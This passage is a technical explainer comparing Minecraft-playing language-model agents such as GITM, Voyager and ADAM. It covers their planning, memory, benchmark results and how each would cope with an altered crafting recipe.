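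Because GITM builds the tree one item at a time, GPT-3.5 never has to write a long plan all at once. DEPS, another language-model planner from 2023, writes the whole plan first and repairs it when a step fails. In *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, Wang, Cai and colleagues count at least 13 sub-goals on the way to a diamond and note that a flawless plan becomes less likely as the number grows. If a model got each of 13 steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would be right only about half the time. In GITM, the model only has to extract one item's requirements from a text in its prompt, and the traversal puts the steps in order.

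### Nine actions from 3,141 tasks

Zhu and colleagues derived their action list from the 3,141 tasks that come with MineDojo. A language model broke each task into simple steps and rewrote each step as a verb with an object, tools and materials. The team then kept the verbs that came up often and merged those with similar functions. Chopping a tree and breaking stone, for instance, can both be `mine`. Each action on the final list has a name, arguments and a short description that tells the planner when to use it. A wooden pickaxe requires four of the nine:

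| Action | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `explore` | object, search strategy | moves around until the object is in view |
| `approach` | object | walks up to an object in view |
| `mine` | object, tool | breaks an object within reach and collects the result |
| `craft` | object, materials, tool | makes the object from items in the inventory |

Others equip an item, attack a creature or dig down to a certain depth.

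The team extracted the list before the agent played, so it is part of what the designers supplied.

### Planning, acting and revising

For each sub-goal, GPT-3.5 receives the five fields, the action list, the agent's inventory and a description of its surroundings. It reasons about the situation and writes a list of actions. In outline, the lists for a wooden pickaxe might be:

```
logs:            explore(log), approach(log), mine(log)
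planks:          craft(planks, from logs)
sticks:          craft(sticks, from planks)
crafting table:  craft(crafting table, from planks)
wooden pickaxe:  craft(wooden pickaxe, from planks
                       and sticks, at crafting table)
```

The scripts carry out the actions in order, and the interface reports whether each one succeeded. If GPT-3.5 leaves out `approach` and `mine` fails because the tree is too far away, the planner receives a report of the failure and the agent's current state, explains what went wrong and writes a new list. The report arrives as soon as an action fails, whereas in Voyager GPT-4 receives feedback only after the whole program has finished or crashed.

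The agent's success is also easier to check, because every goal is a certain number of an item and the inventory shows whether the agent has that many. This check takes the place of Voyager's self-verification.

The scripts carry out much of the task. `explore` searches unfamiliar terrain, and `approach` finds a way around cliffs and water. The information available to such scripts can matter as much as the information given to the model. In a test of other agents, Yi and colleagues limited the language model's observations and questions to what was in plain view, but let the hand-written tools keep using data on hidden blocks. For two models, this setup retained 70% to 98% of the advantage of full access. GITM's scripts don't look through rock for ore, but its results still measure the combined performance of the model and the scripts.

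### Reference plans instead of programs

When the agent reaches a sub-goal, GITM stores the action list that worked. The same sub-goal comes up in many games, with different terrain and a different inventory each time, so the memory collects several lists for it. GPT-3.5 summarises these into a reference plan, which keeps the essential actions and drops those that suited only one situation. For iron ore, this might look as follows:

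```
game 1:  equip stone pickaxe, dig down, explore,
         approach ore, mine ore
game 2:  equip stone pickaxe, dig down, explore,
         attack zombie, explore, approach ore, mine ore
game 3:  explore, approach ore, equip stone pickaxe,
         mine ore

reference plan:
         equip stone pickaxe, dig down, explore,
         approach ore, mine ore
```

When iron ore is the goal again, the planner's prompt includes the reference plan. Successful action lists based on that plan are added to the memory for later summaries.

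When a Voyager program calls a saved skill, the computer runs the stored code exactly as GPT-4 wrote it. In Ghost in the Minecraft, GPT-3.5 instead reads the reference plan as text and writes a new action list each time. It can depart from the plan, for example if the agent is already underground. This makes the memory more flexible, but the model can also make a new mistake in a task that the agent has completed many times.

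A reference plan summarizes several successful games, so it is less likely to depend on a coincidence than a Voyager skill, which enters the library after one success. `craftWoodenPlanks`, for example, works only if there is already a log in the inventory. But a reference plan can't check the inventory, repeat a step until the agent has enough of something, or call another plan. The goal tree combines the plans instead. If an iron pickaxe requires iron ore, the ore is a sub-goal in the tree, and the agent retrieves the plan for it when it reaches that sub-goal.

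The memory therefore affects only how the agent carries out its sub-goals, which come from the knowledge base. An error in the knowledge base could keep the agent looking for the wrong materials, however much it had played.

### All 262 items

Zhu and colleagues tested GITM on their list of 262 items from the Overworld's technology tree. The list excludes items that come only from trading, treasure chests and a few other special sources. GITM obtained every item at least once. By the team's count, all earlier agents combined had obtained 30% of them.

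The team describes the enchanted book as the tree's "ultimate creation". Making one requires an enchanting table, which takes two diamonds, four blocks of obsidian and an ordinary book. Mining the obsidian requires a diamond pickaxe. A player must therefore complete every step needed to get a diamond, and then further steps, to make an enchanted book.

GITM obtained each item at least once, which means that no success rate is zero, but not that it can obtain every item reliably. The breadth is still impressive, because the same nine actions covered the whole list without training a separate agent for each item. With a knowledge base, a new item requires only another lookup, as long as someone has written down how to get it. The total is not comparable with Voyager's average of 63 items, which the agent found within single runs while choosing its own tasks.

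### Diamonds in ten minutes

In the diamond task, the agent starts with nothing in a new world and has ten minutes of play. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond, according to Hafner and colleagues. GITM succeeded in 27 of 40 games, or 67.5%. Zhu and colleagues compared this with the published success rates of three earlier agents: DreamerV3, DEPS and VPT, the agent Baker and colleagues trained on videos.

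| Agent | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 50 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DEPS | 80 | 73.3 | 10 | 0.6 |
| VPT | 100 | 100 | 85 | 20 |
| GITM | 100 | 100 | 95 | 67.5 |

GITM's lead over VPT comes almost entirely after the iron pickaxe. GITM found a diamond in about 71% of the games in which it made the pickaxe (67.5 ÷ 95), compared with 24% for VPT (20 ÷ 85). With the crafting finished, the agent only has to dig to the right depth and search. GITM gets the depth from its wiki text and uses scripts to dig and search, whereas VPT has to choose every key press from the screen image.

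The figure for DreamerV3 is uncertain. Wang, Cai and colleagues put its success rate at 2%, and a later version of the paper by Hafner and colleagues reports 0.4%. All three numbers are far below GITM's, but the agents were not playing under the same conditions:

| Agent | What it receives | How it acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | screen image | keyboard and mouse, including the crafting menus | 10 minutes |
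| DreamerV3 | small screen image, inventory, health | movement controls and ready-made crafting actions; blocks break more easily | 30 minutes |
| DEPS | text for the planner, screen image for the controller | a trained controller using mouse and keyboard actions | 10 minutes |
| GITM | inventory and block data | nine actions carried out by scripts | 10 minutes |

Baker and colleagues, who developed VPT, report that its episodes lasted ten minutes, not the 20 minutes given by Zhu and colleagues and by Wang, Cai and colleagues. GITM and VPT therefore had the same amount of time, and the main difference between them is the interface.

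Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran the DEPS planner in a text-only version of Minecraft, which keeps the recipes and mining rules but doesn't require a controller to walk, dig or search. DEPS got a diamond in 50% of attempts there, but in only 0.6% in the full game. The team concluded that the controller was the main limitation on difficult tasks. GITM's scripts therefore probably account for much of its lead over DEPS. Better planning may account for some of it too, since the DEPS planner failed half the time even in the text-only game.

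Zhu and colleagues also say GITM needs far less computing to train. They list 6,480 days of graphics-processor time for VPT and 17 for DreamerV3, against two days for GITM on a single computer with 32 processor cores. Training GITM means playing games to fill its memory. They claim an improvement of 10,000 times or more, but the days alone give a ratio of 3,240 for VPT and 8.5 for DreamerV3. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to train and run GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's computers, and the work of writing the scripts.

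### What each part added

To find out what each part contributed, the team started with goal decomposition alone and added the others one at a time. Each version played 40 games of the diamond task.

| Version | Success rate | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Goal decomposition alone | 0% | 0 |
| With feedback added | 5% | 2 |
| With external knowledge added | 35% | 14 |
| With memory added (full system) | 67.5% | 27 |

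With decomposition alone, the agent could not revise a plan when an action failed, and it never found a diamond. With feedback, it recovered from some failures and found a diamond in two of 40 games, too few to distinguish confidently from none. Results for DEPS suggest that revision is more useful than the diamond task shows. On 13 tasks that involve iron, DEPS's success rate rose from 0.6% without revisions to 12.6% with as many revisions as fit in the model's prompt, while its diamond rate rose only from 0% to 0.6%.

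The system succeeded twelve more times with external knowledge, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Without it, the system had to rely on what GPT-3.5 had learned about the game in training. The knowledge base contains both recipes and practical advice, such as where to dig, and the experiment doesn't test them separately. Without the knowledge base, GPT-3.5 may have gotten the requirements wrong or sent the agent to the wrong depth.

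Memory added another 13 successes, almost half of the full system's total. This is the clearest sign of learning in GITM, because the reference plans stored in memory are the only part of the system that both comes from the agent's own play and carries over to later games. Feedback also comes from play, but without memory, what the agent learns from it is lost when the game ends.

The agent learned to carry out its sub-goals more reliably. It did not have to discover that iron ore needs a stone pickaxe or that diamonds lie deep underground, because both facts were in the knowledge base. The team added memory only after external knowledge, so the last step shows what experience contributes to an agent that already has the rules, but not how far the agent would get by learning from experience without them.

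All four versions kept the nine actions and the scripts behind them, so the experiment also can't show how well the other parts would do with a weaker interface. One of those versions found no diamonds, so the actions and scripts were not enough on their own. The 67.5% success rate can't be divided neatly between what the designers supplied and what the agent learned, because even the successes that depended on memory also depended on supplied recipes and scripts.

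Newer models can do without much of this material. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four general-purpose agents that received the Mineflayer library, a pathfinding plug-in and a single paragraph about the objective, which was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They received no knowledge base, skill library or instructions on how to play. They won after 27 hours, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

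Faldor and colleagues point out that Gemini 4 Argon learned a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. The run tested whether the agents could turn that knowledge into working programs, not whether they could learn an unfamiliar game. The agents probably already had the recipes that GITM had to look up. They learned other things by playing. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix eventually appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents.

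## Tracing one changed recipe through Voyager and GITM

Suppose Minecraft's recipe for a stone pickaxe changed from three cobblestone and two sticks to three cobblestone and one coal. Neither team tested this change, but their papers and code are detailed enough to show what most parts of Voyager and GITM would do. Assume that both agents have already stored a program or plan for the pickaxe while playing the ordinary game, and that nobody tells them about the change.

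The new recipe is no harder than the old one, because a wooden pickaxe can mine coal ore. But an agent that can't make a stone pickaxe can't mine iron ore, so it can't get iron tools, buckets, compasses or diamonds. Such a change is realistic, because a data pack (a folder of settings files) is enough to create a new recipe, according to the documentation of Minecraft Forge, a toolkit for modifying the game.

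### Voyager's crafting function

The version of `craftItem` that Wang and colleagues print in their prompt calls Mineflayer's `recipesFor` to find a recipe the agent has the ingredients for, so the outcome depends on where Mineflayer gets its recipes. Mineflayer represents recipes with the *prismarine-recipe* library, whose documentation shows a lookup by item number that uses only the data for a named version of the game. This suggests a static table, which would keep the old recipe until someone edited it.

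If the agent lacks the ingredients, a helper function checks every recipe for the item, picks the one with the fewest missing ingredients and lists them in the chat, producing the "I need" messages that helped GPT-4 repair the shovel program. The messages come from the same table as the recipes, so they are only as accurate as that table.

| Agent carries | Table has the old recipe | Table has the new recipe |
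|---|---|---|
| 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | tries the old recipe and gets no pickaxe | posts that it needs 1 more coal |
| 3 cobblestone, 1 coal | posts that it needs 2 more sticks | makes the pickaxe |

With the old recipe table, an agent carrying cobblestone and coal has the right ingredients, but `craftItem` never tries them. Instead, it posts a message to get sticks. Once the agent has sticks, `craftItem` tries the old recipe and reports success or failure, depending on whether Mineflayer raises an error. Neither report mentions coal, so GPT-4 may conclude that the problem is the crafting table or its own code.

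Even if GPT-4 guessed the new recipe, it would have no straightforward way to test it. The prompt instructs it to use `craftItem` instead of Mineflayer's own crafting function, and none of the other functions in the prompt can put a chosen item into the crafting grid.

With an updated table, the message names the new ingredient and its quantity. GPT-4 only has to add a step that mines coal, and Voyager could recover in a round or two. But Voyager would be reading the new recipe from the table rather than discovering it. Anyone who tests Voyager with altered recipes has to decide whether to alter the table too, since the two versions of the test measure different abilities. The paper on ADAM, a later agent, reports how altered recipes affected Voyager.

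### Prior knowledge and the choice of tasks

Voyager could take a long time to detect the change. "Craft 1 stone pickaxe" is already on its list of completed tasks, and its curriculum prompt contains instructions to propose new tasks and repeat old ones only if necessary. The agent might not need another stone pickaxe until the old one wore out.

When the agent does need one, GPT-4 will treat the task as easy if the agent has three cobblestone and two sticks. The questions and answers in the prompt are likely to support this assessment. Voyager's published code saves GPT-3.5's answers and reuses them for similar questions, so it may reuse an answer from before the change. A corrected wiki page could help with new questions, because GPT-3.5 may use a page if it is available and helpful. But the prompt also tells GPT-3.5 to draw on its own knowledge of Minecraft, which still includes sticks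 in the recipe.

If all four rounds fail, Voyager adds the pickaxe to its failed tasks. The prompt lists these as "Failed tasks that are too hard", which suggests that the agent needs more skill or better equipment. GPT-4 may therefore propose the pickaxe again after the agent has improved in other ways, and the agent will fail for the same reason. Voyager has no separate record of recipes where it could note the change.

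### The saved program and how Voyager finds it

A saved program for the pickaxe might do the following:

```
if there is no wooden pickaxe: craft one
if there are fewer than 3 cobblestone: mine more
if there are fewer than 2 sticks: craft some    <- outdated
if there is no crafting table nearby: place one
craftItem(stone pickaxe)
```

Only the third line is wrong. GPT-4 could replace it with a step that mines coal, and the new program would work if the table were also updated. Discarding the whole skill would waste the steps that are still useful.

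Retrieval doesn't help the agent detect the problem. The search matches programs by purpose, and the old program still has the right purpose. It will probably be among the five programs in GPT-4's prompt, which are labeled "useful programs" and come with an instruction to reuse them as much as possible. The retrieval test by Wang and colleagues measured whether the search finds the relevant skill, not whether that skill still works.

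The published code of Wang and colleagues shows that the system searches again before each retry and includes the latest chat messages in the search. With an updated table, those messages mention coal and may bring up a program for mining it. With the old table, they mention sticks and may bring up a program for crafting sticks, which the agent doesn't need.

Voyager's code adds a program to the library when GPT-4 judges the task a success. It never retests stored programs or removes those that have stopped working, though some later skill libraries do. An old program leaves the active library only if GPT-4 gives a new one exactly the same name. The new program then replaces it, and every other program that calls it by name gets the corrected version.

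If GPT-4 gives the new program a different name, the library keeps both programs, and older programs continue to call the outdated one. This could easily happen because GPT-4 makes up the names. Wang and colleagues show a shovel program named `craftStoneShovelWithTable` but elsewhere mention `craftStoneShovel`. The search might even rank the old pickaxe program above the new one, since GPT-3.5's suggestion for the task is likely to mention sticks.

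An outdated program can also run when its code is not in GPT-4's prompt, because new programs can call any program in the library. A program for mining iron might call the old pickaxe program, which would fail at the crafting table. GPT-4 would then have to trace the error through code that may not be in its prompt.

### Voyager's self-verification

Self-verification is the part of Voyager most likely to detect that something is wrong. After the program runs, GPT-4 checks the inventory, finds no stone pickaxe and rejects the result. This works under any recipe because the check depends only on whether the agent has the item.

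The criticism that comes with the rejection is less reliable. The worked example for a wooden pickaxe includes the recipe in its advice, so GPT-4 would probably follow that pattern and recommend three cobblestone and two sticks for a stone pickaxe. The next prompt for writing code would then contain the outdated recipe, even though the rejection was correct.

GPT-4 can also miss the failure, because it checks only the final state. If the agent is still carrying an old stone pickaxe when it tries to make another, GPT-4 may mark the attempt as a success, and Voyager would then save a program that had made nothing.

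### GITM's recipe text and goal tree

In GITM, the recipe is written down in the knowledge base. Zhu and colleagues turn each of MineDojo's recipes into a sentence with the same structure, and they add paragraphs from the wiki about how to obtain the item. For the stone pickaxe, the sentence would change as follows:

```
old:  Crafting 1 stone pickaxe requires 3 cobblestone
      and 2 sticks as the material and crafting table
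      as the tool.
new:  Crafting 1 stone pickaxe requires 3 cobblestone
      and 1 coal as the material and crafting table
      as the tool.
```

If nobody edits the sentence, GPT-3.5 copies the sticks from it into the goal, because its prompt includes an instruction to use the supplied text "instead of purely depending on your own knowledge". That instruction is sensible as long as the text is right. The agent then collects cobblestone and sticks, and `craft` fails.

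The interface reports the failure and gives a reason. *Ghost in the Minecraft* lists three reasons `craft` can fail: too few materials, no place to put the crafting table or furnace, and an error from MineDojo. Voyager's messages name the missing ingredient, but this report may not. The planner's prompt also includes the goal, which still lists two sticks. The planner can revise its list of actions, but it can't correct the goal tree or the knowledge base. In the diamond task, GPT-3.5 had up to 30 calls for each sub-goal, so it could use all of them on new ways to craft the pickaxe from the wrong materials.

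The agent might make the pickaxe by accident if it were carrying coal. MineDojo's `craft` action takes only the item's name. If GITM's script passes on just the name, the game could use the coal even though the planner had listed sticks. The feedback on inventory changes would then show one coal missing and the sticks still there. This is good evidence of the new recipe, but GITM has no step that would use it to correct the old one. It would store the successful action list, which still specifies sticks.

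### What editing the knowledge base would repair

A person could correct the recipe sentence in a minute, and the instruction to rely on supplied text would then help. GPT-3.5 would have a reason to write coal in the goal even though its training data associates stone pickaxes with sticks. The tree for the pickaxe would change like this:

```
before                         after
stone pickaxe (1)              stone pickaxe (1)
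|-- cobblestone (3)            |-- cobblestone (3)
|     `-- wooden pickaxe       |     `-- wooden pickaxe
|-- sticks (2)                 |-- coal (1)
|     `-- planks (2)           |     `-- wooden pickaxe
`-- crafting table             `-- crafting table
```

The edit would also correct the tree for every item that depends on the pickaxe, including the diamond, because GITM looks up each item's requirements separately. But in Voyager, several programs may contain the outdated ingredients.

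Other parts of GITM would not change with the recipe sentence:

| Part of GITM | Effect of correcting the sentence |
|---|---|
| Wiki paragraphs about the pickaxe | may still mention sticks |
| Goal trees that include the pickaxe | corrected if the wiki text doesn't interfere |
| Stored plan for the pickaxe | still lists sticks |
| Stored plan for iron ore | unchanged and still correct |
| Example recipes in the prompt | unchanged |

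The wiki paragraphs matter because GPT-3.5 gets its facts from all the retrieved text. If one passage specifies coal and another sticks, the model's prior knowledge favours sticks, so an editor would have to specify coal in both. The prompt for writing goals also contains a complete example for a wooden pickaxe, with three planks and two sticks. The example is still correct in this thought experiment, but it would contradict the knowledge base if the wooden pickaxe's recipe changed instead.

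The stored plan is harder to correct because it comes from the agent's own play. The planner always uses the first action sequence on the sub-goal's list as its reference. The system adds new successful sequences to the end and, once there are five, replaces them with a summary written by GPT-3.5.

Suppose the list for the stone pickaxe contains one summary from before the change. The planner receives a goal that specifies coal and a reference plan that specifies sticks. GPT-3.5 can follow the goal and ignore the outdated ingredient, but the old plan stays first on the list until the agent has succeeded four more times. GPT-3.5 then combines the one plan that uses sticks with the four that use coal into a new summary, which will probably specify coal. Failures don't affect this process because the memory records only successes.

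This assumes the agent still finds the old plan. The memory's keys are sub-goals, but Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether a key includes the materials or only the item's name. If it includes the materials, the corrected goal would have a new key, and the planner would start without a reference plan.

The plan for iron ore needs no correction either way, because it starts with a stone pickaxe already in the inventory and doesn't depend on how the agent made the pickaxe. Keeping the tree separate from the plans limits the error to one entry, which a person could delete.

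### What the agents learn and what they are given

Voyager and GITM both learn the order of steps in a task, such as equipping a pickaxe before digging or placing a crafting table before crafting. Voyager's programs also include logic for when to check, repeat or stop an action. The published fishing program, for example, tries again if the game cancels an attempt. Most of this knowledge would still be useful after the recipe changed.

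Voyager also learns how to combine skills, because the calls between programs stay in the code until GPT-4 rewrites it. GITM combines skills according to its goal tree, so the order of the sub-goals can change as soon as someone corrects a recipe.

The rules come from the models' training, Mineflayer's table and GITM's knowledge base. When one of Voyager's programs fails, the "I need" message can correct GPT-4's mistake about the ingredients. That message comes from Mineflayer's table, so the correction only resembles learning a recipe from experience. To learn a rule by experiment, an agent would have to try different ingredients and compare the results, and neither system has a procedure for this.

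When Wang and colleagues tested Voyager in a new world, they changed the terrain but kept the rules. All four tasks require iron, so the agent normally has to make a stone pickaxe first. If the pickaxe recipe had also changed but Mineflayer's recipe table had not, Voyager could have failed all four tasks, unless it found a stone pickaxe or some iron in a chest. Its success is therefore no evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar rules.

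### Changes that Minecraft has already made

Minecraft updates have changed facts that both systems use. According to GITM's wiki text, diamonds are common at levels 10 to 12. This was good advice for the version GITM plays, where the bottom of the world is level 0. An update in late 2021 extended the world down to level −64 and made diamonds more common towards the bottom. Voyager plays a later version, and one of its published programs mines deepslate, a type of rock, below level 0.

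GITM depends heavily on digging at the right depth. Zhu and colleagues say the agent found more diamonds with the knowledge base because it includes information about where to dig. The knowledge base also helped the agent make more iron pickaxes, which explains some of the increase. Without it, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 8 of 40 games and found a diamond in 2 of those. With it, the agent made the pickaxe in 23 games and found a diamond in 14. The share of pickaxes that led to a diamond rose from 25% to 61%. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the agent searching at a better depth.

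If GITM used the same text in a newer version of the game, it would still find some diamonds at levels 10 to 12, though fewer than further down. This error is harder to detect than one caused by a changed recipe. Crafting with the wrong ingredients fails every time, but searching at the wrong depth only takes longer on average, and a long search could also be bad luck. Correcting the wiki text would not be enough, because the action for digging down takes a level as its argument, and a stored plan for diamonds could still send the agent to level 11.

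In September 2025, an update called The Copper Age added the copper sword and chestplate to Minecraft, items that GPT-4 had earlier mistakenly treated as real. Crafting a copper sword would now be a reasonable task in a current version.

The agent would also need up-to-date tables to complete it. With tables from an older version, `craftItem` would stop with an error message that no item had that name, just as it did for the acacia axe. That message was correct about the axe, but here it would lead GPT-4 to give up on an item that exists.

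## ADAM: learning recipes by experiment after they were altered

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2025) altered Minecraft's crafting recipes, in a test much like the one imagined for the stone pickaxe, and compared Voyager with their own agent, ADAM. To find out what an action requires, ADAM runs it and compares the inventory before and after. It then uses a language model to guess which items mattered, and checks the guess by taking those items away one at a time.

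With altered recipes, Voyager needed about twelve times as many steps to make a wooden tool and never made an iron one. ADAM still obtained diamonds in two of three runs. But the two agents had different actions, feedback and starting conditions, so the gap has several possible causes.

### Running an action with everything in the inventory

ADAM has six movements and 41 prepared actions, each a script for collecting, crafting or smelting something. Its language model, GPT-4 Turbo, is given a letter for each action instead of a name such as `craftPlanks`, which would reveal what the action does. Only `gatherWoodLog` is available at first. Certain items unlock more actions. For example, a log unlocks `craftPlanks`.

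To study an action, ADAM starts a copy of the game with an inventory that holds every item it has seen so far. It runs the action once and records which items the action used up and which it produced. Yu and Lu call this sampling, and ADAM repeats it because the result of a single run can be misleading. One example in their prompt lists five attempts to mine redstone. Three produce redstone, and all five produce other rocks, such as cobblestone or granite.

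Starting with a full inventory makes a changed recipe much easier to find. Suppose again that a stone pickaxe takes three cobblestone and one coal, that ADAM has already seen coal, and that its script can carry out the new recipe. The record would look like this:

```
before:    logs, planks, sticks, crafting table,
           wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, coal
used up:   cobblestone, coal
gained:    stone pickaxe
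```

The game takes the ingredients a recipe requires, and the record shows which ones are gone, so ADAM doesn't have to guess that coal is one of them. The record doesn't show items that the action needs but doesn't use up, such as a crafting table or a pickaxe, so ADAM has to identify those in another way.

### Guessing the causes

GPT-4 Turbo receives the records for one action and lists the items the action needs and the items it produces. Items also have letters, but only to keep the answers short. The prompt lists which letter stands for which item, so the model can use its existing knowledge of items such as logs and planks.

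The prompt also includes the game rule that smelting takes fuel and a furnace, and the reasoning in one worked example includes the rule that crafting requires a crafting table as well as raw materials. Yu and Lu chose redstone and redstone torches for the worked examples because neither is in the technology tree that ADAM has to learn. This avoids revealing particular recipes from the tree, but the general rule about crafting tables still applies to items in it.

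That rule leads to a mistake in the paper's example. Because an action used up logs and produced planks, GPT-4 Turbo classifies it as crafting and lists two causes, the log and the crafting table. The table is unnecessary, since players can make planks in the small crafting grid they always carry.

### Removing one item at a time

ADAM corrects such mistakes with interventions. It removes every unit of one item from the inventory, then repeats the action to see whether the product still appears.

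Before removing anything, ADAM starts a game with only the guessed causes and runs the action. If the product never appears, the guess has left something out, and removing more items can't repair it. The model then guesses again, and if that keeps failing, ADAM collects new records. If the product does appear, ADAM tests the causes separately:

```
guess:               log + crafting table -> planks

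both present:        planks      the guess is sufficient
no log:              no planks   keep log -> planks
no crafting table:   planks      delete crafting table -> planks

learned:             log -> planks
```

By default, the project's code (YuShu's *Initial commit*) takes two samples per action and tries each test up to two times. If nothing goes wrong, learning about planks from this guess takes six runs: two samples, one run with both causes, two without the log, and one without the crafting table.

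ADAM deletes an edge if either of its two tries without the item succeeds. This suits a game in which actions sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, but both tries can still fail by chance. If a mining script finds ore only 70% of the time, both tries without an irrelevant item will fail in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3), and ADAM will keep an edge that doesn't belong in the graph.

Interchangeable items could also cause errors. In the test Yu and Lu describe, ADAM removes one item at a time, starting from the complete guess each time. If either of two fuels could smelt iron, smelting would still work after removing just one of them, so ADAM would delete both edges. The published code avoids this by leaving each item it finds unnecessary out of the remaining tests. The second fuel is then necessary, so its edge stays.

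ADAM combines the edges for all its actions into a dependency graph. When it has learned about every item a task requires, it starts the task with an empty inventory. One call to GPT-4 Turbo uses the graph to divide the task into steps, and another chooses the next action.

The graph contains no quantities. ADAM learns that a stone pickaxe requires cobblestone, but not that it requires three, and a change from three cobblestone to five would not change the graph. GPT-4 Turbo has to estimate the amounts from the inventory, recent actions or its prior knowledge. The scripts reduce this problem by collecting in bulk, for example 12 logs or 16 blocks of stone at a time.

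### How close the graph came to the real one

Yu and Lu measured accuracy with the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of edges that someone would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the correct one. Consider a small example:

```
correct:   log -> planks     planks -> sticks
learned:   log -> planks     crafting table -> planks
```

The learned graph is at a distance of 2 from the correct graph because it has one extra edge and one missing edge. An empty graph lacks all 32 edges of the correct graph in this experiment, so its distance is 32.

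Two techniques besides interventions affect ADAM's results. It considers only one action at a time, which keeps the number of items small, and it rules out any edge from a later event to an earlier one. The team added both techniques to ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, the text agents from the Voyager experiments. They also gave ADAM's records to the causal-discovery part of CDHRL, a reinforcement-learning agent that builds its skills around causal relationships.

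| Method | Distance from the correct graph |
|---|---|
| ADAM | 2 ± 2 |
| AutoGPT with both techniques | 4 ± 2 |
| Reflexion with both techniques | 4 ± 2 |
| ReAct with both techniques | 5 ± 2 |
| CDHRL, one action at a time | 6 ± 2 |
| CDHRL | 10 ± 4 |
| ADAM without the two techniques | 19 ± 6 |
| AutoGPT | 24 ± 6 |
| Reflexion | 24 ± 9 |
| Empty graph | 32 |

ADAM's graph is the most accurate, but most of the improvement comes from the two simpler techniques, which cut ADAM's distance from 19 to 2 and Reflexion's from 24 to 4. Reflexion and AutoGPT performed no interventions, yet with the same techniques their distances were only two edges greater than ADAM's, a difference no larger than the reported variation.

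Yu and Lu also state that competing methods had at least 30% errors or omissions. That is correct for CDHRL in its original form (10 ÷ 32 is 31%), but a distance of 4 is about 13% (4 ÷ 32).

In a longer run, ADAM learned about each of its 41 actions. The team measured the effect of interventions using only collecting actions, whose records are cluttered with unrelated items. They allowed 20 steps per action and counted each failure as 20 steps. On that measure, ADAM learned up to 4.4 times faster with interventions than without them.

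### Results in the ordinary game

The main comparison used Minecraft 1.19 and GPT-4 Turbo for every agent. Each agent had three runs of up to 200 steps (one action per step). ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT used ADAM's module for running and recording actions, along with the two techniques. "Voyager Guided" is Voyager with the test's goals, such as obtaining diamonds, added to its curriculum. "ADAM Parallel" runs several copies of the game at once. A fraction shows how many of the three runs succeeded; if no fraction is given, all three did.

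| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 51 ± 19 (2/3) | 96 (1/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Reflexion | 60 ± 27 | 122 ± 56 (2/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT | 49 ± 20 (2/3) | 103 ± 45 (2/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Voyager | 8 ± 2 | 10 ± 3 | 27 ± 11 | 113 ± 41 (2/3) |
| Voyager Guided | 7 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 24 ± 9 | 75 ± 20 (2/3) |
| ADAM | 23 ± 5 | 33 ± 8 | 53 ± 16 | 68 ± 21 |
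| ADAM Parallel | 12 ± 2 | 18 ± 3 | 29 ± 5 | 34 ± 7 |

In this rerun, Voyager's scores for wooden, stone and iron tools are close to those Wang and colleagues originally reported, so the rerun is a reasonable baseline for the altered game.

Learning by experiment takes extra time when the language model can already give the correct rules. ADAM took about three times as many steps as Voyager to make its first wooden and stone tools, and twice as many for iron. ADAM caught up only at the diamond, which Voyager failed to obtain in one run of each version.

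Yu and Lu report that ADAM obtains diamonds 2.2 times faster than the best earlier agent. That figure compares ADAM Parallel, which needed 34 steps, with Voyager Guided, which needed 75. Playing one game at a time, ADAM needed 68 steps, and its lead over Voyager Guided was well within the variation between runs. The parallel step counts are about half the ordinary ones throughout, as one would expect if two simultaneous runs count as one step. Parallel play shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of experiments.

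### Results with altered recipes

For the second test, Yu and Lu altered the crafting recipes so that they no longer matched the wiki or the rest of the web. A diagram of item icons shows the new technology tree, with red arrows for removed dependencies and blue arrows for added ones. The text does not name the items or give quantities, so another team would have trouble repeating the test exactly, and it is hard to say which change stopped a particular agent.

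The agents, the number of runs and the limit of 200 steps were the same as before.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 91 ± 34 (2/3) | 139 (1/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Reflexion | 76 ± 28 (2/3) | 120 ± 40 (2/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| AutoGPT | 82 ± 25 (2/3) | 124 (1/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Voyager | 95 ± 33 (2/3) | 152 ± 43 (2/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Voyager Guided | 108 ± 35 (2/3) | 176 (1/3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
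| ADAM | 28 ± 4 | 52 ± 14 | 94 ± 27 | 109 ± 34 (2/3) |
| ADAM Parallel | 15 ± 2 | 31 ± 7 | 54 ± 14 | 61 ± 18 (2/3) |

After the recipes were altered, the average number of steps Voyager needed rose from 8 to 95 for a wooden tool and from 10 to 152 for a stone one. One run in three produced neither tool, and the averages appear to leave out failed runs, so they understate the slowdown. Raw iron was the most advanced item that any competing agent obtained, and ADAM obtained it 4.6 times faster than the best of them.

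ADAM slowed down too, but much less. It needed 1.2 times as many steps as in the ordinary game for a wooden tool and between 1.6 and 1.8 times as many for the later milestones. Some slowdown makes sense even for an agent that learns every rule from scratch, because the altered tech tree may be harder to complete. GPT-4 Turbo's guesses may also have been slightly worse.

With only three runs per agent, the difference between two diamonds and none could be luck. The evidence from iron tools is stronger. The two versions of ADAM made them in all six of their runs, while the two versions of Voyager made none in six, although both Voyager versions had succeeded every time in the ordinary game.

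### Voyager's error messages

Yu and Lu say in an appendix that they left Voyager's feedback unchanged. Its crafting function still posted messages about missing ingredients, and they acknowledge that these messages may not have matched the altered recipes.

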